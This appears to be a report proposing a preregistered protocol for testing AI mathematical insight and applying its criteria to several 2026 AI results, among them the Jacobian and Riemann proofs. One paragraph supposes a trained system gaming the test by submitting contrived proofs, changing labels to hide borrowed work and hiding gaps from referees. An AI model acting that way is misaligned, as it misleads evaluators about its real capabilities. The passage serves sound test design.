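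Registering a test means publishing the question, the version of the system, the budget and the role of any people before the first run. If the question has to stay secret, the evaluator can instead publish its hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the question. The registry must also keep failed and abandoned tests.

### A sample protocol

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) gives a template for claims about AI capability. A claim should state which tools can do which tasks, at what expense, with how much human supervision, at what rate and to what standard. The protocol below specifies these details before the test, using example numbers for a test in March 2027.

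| Item | What the evaluators publish or seal beforehand |
|---|---|
| Claim | The system has a novel insight on at least 5 of 20 problems, for no more than $500 a problem |
| Problems | Ten unpublished results and ten open problems, which outsiders draw at random from a longer list, with the exact wording and any variants that count |
| Reference set | Everything publicly available by 1 March 2027, and the prompt and files; two specialists search for up to ten hours per solution, and only a work that states the main idea counts as prior art |
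| Baseline | The best three models available on 1 March 2027, including the developer's own earlier models, make 20 attempts each at every problem |
| Importance | Three specialists grade each problem on Epoch AI's four-step scale; the middle grade stands, and only a "solid result" or better counts towards the claim |
| Attempts | Five runs per problem within the budget, after which the system submits one solution or none; the evaluators keep every log |
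| Human role | Nobody gives mathematical help after the run starts |
| Referees | Five per problem, who read AI and human solutions in the same format without knowing their source |

Before reading any solution, each referee answers the first question below. The others come afterwards.

1. Which approaches would you try, and how likely is each to work?
2. Is the solution correct, or could a specialist repair it without your checking the repair?
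3. What is its main idea, in one sentence?
4. Does any earlier work state that idea, and does the solution cite it?
5. Was the idea on your list?

A solution counts as a novel insight if at least four referees find it correct, nobody finds the idea in the reference set, no more than one referee had listed it, and none of the 60 baseline attempts contains it. If all 60 attempts fail, the baseline models' average chance of success is below about 5 per cent per attempt. *ProofCouncil* gives the cost of a single query in the second batch as about $12. At that price, the 1,200 baseline attempts would cost about $14,400. If someone later finds an earlier paper containing the idea, the evaluators publish the correction beside the original verdict.

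Training a system to do well on this test could distort the results in several ways. The baseline rewards ideas that other models don't have, so the system might learn to avoid the simplest proof and submit a contrived one. Referees noticed the borrowing in Problem 2 partly because the labels matched, and a system could learn to change them. Many solutions in the second batch explained the easy steps in detail but gave too little detail on the hard ones. Training a system to satisfy referees might make such gaps harder to find, so evaluators should also ask for a Lean proof where practical.

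Developers could also keep the public baseline weak by not releasing their best models, which is why the protocol includes their earlier models. Using new problems each time would make it harder to train a system for particular answers, but not for the general type of problem, in which someone else has chosen a precise statement. A system could get full marks by excelling at such problems without ever asking an interesting question of its own.

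## What verdicts do the criteria give on AI results of 2026?

Nobody applied such a protocol to the best-known AI results of 2026, and it is too late now that specialists have read the solutions. But we can ask the same five questions about each result and see whether the evidence answers them:

1. Was it new to the published record?
2. Could experts have foreseen it?
3. Had anyone ranked the problem as important beforehand?
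4. How much of the work did people do?
5. Was it combinational, exploratory or transformational in Boden's sense?

The verdicts below are this report's own and were made after the results came out, so they test whether the criteria are clear, not whether the criteria could have identified these results in advance.

### The unit distance conjecture

Erdős knew how to arrange *n* points in a grid so that about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs are exactly one unit apart, where *C* is a constant. This exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could keep it a fixed amount above 1. OpenAI's model refuted this by constructing arbitrarily large sets with at least *n*^(1 + δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ > 0. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a general-purpose model it was testing on a collection of Erdős problems, with no extra software to guide the model's search. According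 to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a shorter version of the proof, followed by their individual comments. Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. They have degree 2 because two whole numbers specify each one. The model instead used number systems of higher and higher degree. A system of degree 2*f* gives at most *A*^*f* points and roughly *B*^*f* or more pairs at unit distance, where *A* and *B* don't depend on *f* and *B* is larger than *A*. For *n* points, the number of pairs is therefore at least about *n*^(log *B*/log *A*), and this exponent stays above 1 as *f* grows. The amount by which it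 exceeds 1, δ, is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the shorter proof, but Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014.

The result was new, but most of its ingredients were already known. Number theorists have known since the 1960s how to build the infinite towers of number systems that the proof relies on, and others have used these towers to design codes and pack spheres. Melanie Matchett Wood complained that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related work.

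It is harder to say whether experts could have foreseen the idea, because one of them nearly did. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number systems of bounded degree. He also thought of letting the degree grow, which he found "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. Sawin explains that the idea looked unpromising because any fixed number system gives Erdős's bound again, so there was no reason to expect a sequence of them to do better. In Simonton's terms, *p* was not close to zero for experts who were looking for a counterexample, but *v*, their confidence that the idea would work, was low.

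Wood believes the experts who commented on the proof would have found a counterexample themselves if, a month earlier, they had spent as much time looking for one together as they later spent on the AI's solution. She adds that nobody had any particular reason to bring them together. Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to look at a finished proof and "declare it obvious after the fact".

Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits and the reconstruction takes time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*, because an expert without the hints could try all 2^*k* possibilities. Gowers's first hint is to look for a counterexample. This hint would be worth one bit if experts thought a proof and a disproof equally likely, but −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3 bits, to an expert who gave the conjecture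 only a 5 per cent chance of being false. The other hints are to generalise the best known construction, and to use number systems of increasing degree with primes of bounded size. Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short, and shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's human proof on the related problem of distinct distances.

The problem was clearly important, since Bloom had put it in his top ten on 16 April and Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or disproof. Noga Alon called the solution an outstanding achievement. Bloom was more reserved about the ideas. He thinks mathematicians learned from them that number theory has more to offer geometry than they suspected, but that some people in the field may be a little disappointed because the proof brought no powerful new geometric tools.

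The proof is combinational because it applies towers of number systems to a question about points in the plane. It is also exploratory, since Bloom sees it as a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's construction. Arul Shankar says it changes the paradigm, because Erdős fixed the number system and varied the primes, while the model did the reverse. But Shankar also says number theorists in some other areas already make this switch, so the proof at most transformed how people approach this problem.

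### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to turn each list of *n* numbers into another list of *n* numbers. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map is reversible near every point. The conjecture says that a single polynomial map then reverses it everywhere.

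On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a three-variable counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on the social media platform X. Tao (2026) reproduces it in three lines in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. The map has Jacobian determinant −2 everywhere but sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. The conjecture is therefore false for three or more variables, but the two-variable case is still open.

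Anyone can check the formula in minutes, but the formula doesn't show the idea behind it. Terence Tao said that in this form it looks like "a massive miracle". For the determinant of a map of this degree to be constant, as many as 1,329 coefficients must be zero. The map's three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to choose, 120 each, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it.

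An explanation followed within days. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could have been the linear polynomial, so three inputs give the same output. If the linear and quadratic polynomials share no root, it stays clear which root came from which polynomial when the cubic changes slightly, so the multiplication is locally reversible. The difficult part is choosing a three-dimensional slice of these pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao found a slice that works but had no fully satisfactory geometric reason why it does. In August, *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) gave an explanation that doesn't depend on coordinates. It credits an early version of the geometric explanation, also found using AI, to a comment Andy Jiang made the day after Alpöge's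 post.

Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, describes how quickly others built on the formula. Gallagher found an infinite family of counterexamples the next day, and three days after that Speyer explained them using the tangent lines of a plane curve. In September Arno van den Essen, author of a 2000 book on the conjecture, published a note, *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. But specialists who knew the elementary tools had missed the formula for 87 years, so its simplicity in retrospect is poor evidence that they could have foreseen it. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* quotes a 2017 forum post that comes closest to a prediction. Its writer said that, for all anyone knew, "some smart undergraduate" could simply write down a counterexample, but did not predict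 the formula itself.

Stephen Smale had marked the problem as important by including it in his 1998 list of 18 problems. *How much has discovery accelerated?* counts five of them as resolved by August, and only this one with help from AI.

It is less clear how much people contributed. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Alpöge's announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's Claude Fable with work leading to the map. We would need a record of the prompts and failed attempts to say more. The discovery was exploratory, because the formula was always among the maps the conjecture covered. It overturned a widespread expectation, but mathematicians knew the conjecture was unproved, so the conjecture was not a rule of their subject.

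### Sauer's technique on two unrelated problems

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to an unreleased model. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6 per cent of the problems attempted. The model solved special cases of another 27 per cent of the 372. Most of the results are general proofs, and 21 per cent are counterexamples. This is relevant to Gowers's suspicion in May that AI might do better at finding counterexamples.

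The five questions can have different answers for each of the 372 problems. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection that mathematicians started two days after the release, mixes judgements of results, ideas and OpenAI's conduct. Tim Santens had regarded the theorem about the zeros of the zeta function as "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems in group theory on the list, and noticed that some people were still calling the solved problems in their own fields unimportant. Henry Wilton thought the papers varied wildly in quality and would take months to check and digest. He also complained that OpenAI had not explained how it chose the problems. Nicholas Williams pointed out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures are.

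Strong praise for a result doesn't always extend to its ideas. In the Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that one of the proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal". The mathematician Frank Calegari said that nobody had imagined proving the zeta function theorem without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Yet according to Leech and colleagues, the paper on that theorem describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

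Roman Sauer's reaction is more useful because it concerns a particular idea. Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a manifold (a space that looks flat close up, like the surface of a sphere) with a related object made of layers. The construction comes from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun on the curvature of spaces, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work. Both papers reappeared in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335, which Sauer said "could not be farther apart". Sauer was stunned and called the solutions "deeply creative".

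This counts as an insight under a combinational reading. The technique and the problems were already known, but judging by Sauer's account, nobody had brought them together. The connection is also intelligible, because the technique helps solve the problems. Sauer knows the technique better than almost anyone and had often used it in unexpected places, so Sauer's surprise is good evidence that the connection was not obvious.

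Sauer's reaction isn't conclusive evidence, since Sauer may never have thought about either problem and was writing in the excitement of the first days. A list of likely approaches written before the release would have been better evidence. But hindsight bias usually makes a solution look more obvious than it was, so surprise that remains after reading the solution deserves more weight than a claim that anyone could have found it.

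The same solutions don't count under a transformational reading. Nothing Sauer describes changes a rule that mathematicians had accepted, and the model didn't give the field a new technique, because the one it used was already in print. In Wiggins's terms, somebody working on problem 207 may now add the technique to their own *T*, but the community's *R* hasn't changed. Whoever first thought of replacing a manifold with a layered object has a better claim to have transformed something.

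Anyone who concludes that the model had no insight must apply the same standard to people. Sauer begins with the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they skilfully apply again and again. If reusing a trick in an unexpected place can't be an insight, then most of Sauer's own successes with it weren't insights either.

Two successes on unrelated problems are also better evidence that the model can transfer techniques between fields than one success would be. To estimate how reliably it does so, we would need to know how often it tried the technique on other problems and failed.

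### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, published a short statement with the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By Alpöge's account, the work built on an argument in OpenAI's October release that resembled one by Stepanov, who had proved a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis. Alpöge recognised the resemblance, chose a simplified setting in which to combine the argument with another idea, and guided Claude to that setting. The timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. Near the end, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me".

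In one example, the proof needed a substitute for a step in Stepanov's argument that has no direct equivalent for whole numbers. Ideas from the simplified setting led Alpöge and Claude to try chaining together theta lifts, a known way of carrying functions with certain symmetries from one setting to another. Claude suggested using a chain of √*X* lifts for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, or about a thousand lifts for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but added, "And yet, what else could it be?"

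This is the most direct report of an idea from Claude, but nobody else has been able to assess the idea in context. A written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the Lean code. Alpöge also admits to having little mastery of some of the mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to take years to distil the ideas. The early comments summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) are about the breadth of the proof. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist, says that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

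A human manuscript complicates the question of novelty. On the same day, Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, released a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who used no AI. Brian Conrad had been checking it for months. If the draft had been correct, the Riemann hypothesis would already have been proved privately, though not in the published record. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Masullo also considers it far from ready and that its approach differs from Alpöge and Claude's. Their result is therefore new whether it is compared with published work alone or with private work as well, and a later repair to the draft would not change that.

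Hardly anyone expected the proof so soon. Mowshowitz reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus were predicting a date in the 2040s as recently as July, and about 2035 just before the announcement. Some of these forecasts were probably out of date, since people don't revise them continuously. Claude, when asked for the chance of a proof within 40 days, had put it at 0.05 per cent. But all these forecasts were about the date of a proof, not its method.

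### An enzyme system

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found a previously unknown enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. CNN's October article *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reported that the new system's function was still unknown. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but he suspected that people had guided the search more than the company implied. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

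If Mestre is right about the overlap, the finding was new to the published record but not H-creative. It may still have been P-creative if nothing from Copenhagen reached the model through its training data, its prompts or the people guiding it. Another team's success suggests specialists could have made the discovery, though it doesn't show how many would have. Nobody had published anything about the enzyme system, so nobody had ranked it as important. Its value depends partly on what it does. Searching databases for systems like a known one is exploratory.

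### The verdicts compared

The table uses Sauer's two problems to represent the October release. A dagger marks a verdict that would change under another reasonable reading of the question. "Unclear" and "disputed" mean that facts are missing, so a better definition would not settle the verdict.

| Result | New to the published record? | Foreseeable by experts? | Ranked important beforehand? | Human share | Kind of creativity |
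|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | Yes | No † | Yes, in April 2026 | Small † | Combinational or exploratory † |
| Jacobian conjecture | Yes | No | Yes, in 1998 | Unclear | Exploratory |
| October release, problems 207 and 335 | Apparently | Apparently not | No known ranking | Small † | Combinational |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Date no, method unclear † | Yes, in 1900 | Large | Unclear |
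| Enzyme system | Yes † | Unclear | No | Disputed | Exploratory |

The verdicts on importance are the firmest, because the lists predate the solutions. The verdict that the three famous results are new is also firm. Only the enzyme system's verdict on newness depends on whether "new" means new in print or new to everyone.

Whether experts could have foreseen the solution to the unit distance conjecture depends on what they would have had to do. If they had to expect a disproof, the answer is no, because they did not expect one. If it is enough that one expert considered number systems of growing degree, the answer is yes, because Tsimerman did, though without expecting the idea to work. Wood also answers yes for a group of suitable experts who had been told to look for a counterexample. A dated baseline of specialists who are given the problem without hints would avoid this ambiguity, and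 the decision to look for a counterexample would then count as part of the achievement.

The human share of the work depends on which stages we count. Nobody helped OpenAI's model while it produced the unit distance proof, so on Google DeepMind's scale the work would probably get an A for autonomy. But Erdős posed the problem, OpenAI's staff checked the solution, and outside mathematicians simplified it and explained why it matters. Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof included choosing the approach, so it is large whichever stages we count, and that proof would get a C.

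None of the four classified results is transformational in the strict sense of changing the accepted rules of a field. Somebody who requires transformation would therefore not count the unit distance proof or Sauer's two cases as insights, but somebody who accepts combinations would. The two could agree on every fact about the proofs and still disagree, because they define "insight" differently.

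The Jacobian counterexample raises a different problem, because it is possible to find a formula without understanding why it works. If Claude found the formula by multiplying polynomials in the way Tao describes, it had the insight that others later explained. If it found the formula another way, the insight into why it works may belong to Jiang, Speyer and Tao, with some help from AI. Either is consistent with the formula, so only a record of Claude's work could settle the question.

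The sample protocol requires a referee to state the proof's main idea in one sentence, and no referee can yet do this for the Riemann hypothesis. Specialists may manage it once a readable proof exists, but by then they will no longer be able to say reliably what they would have tried. Number theorists who haven't studied the argument could still write down their preferred approaches now, although anyone who has read Alpöge's statement has had a substantial hint.
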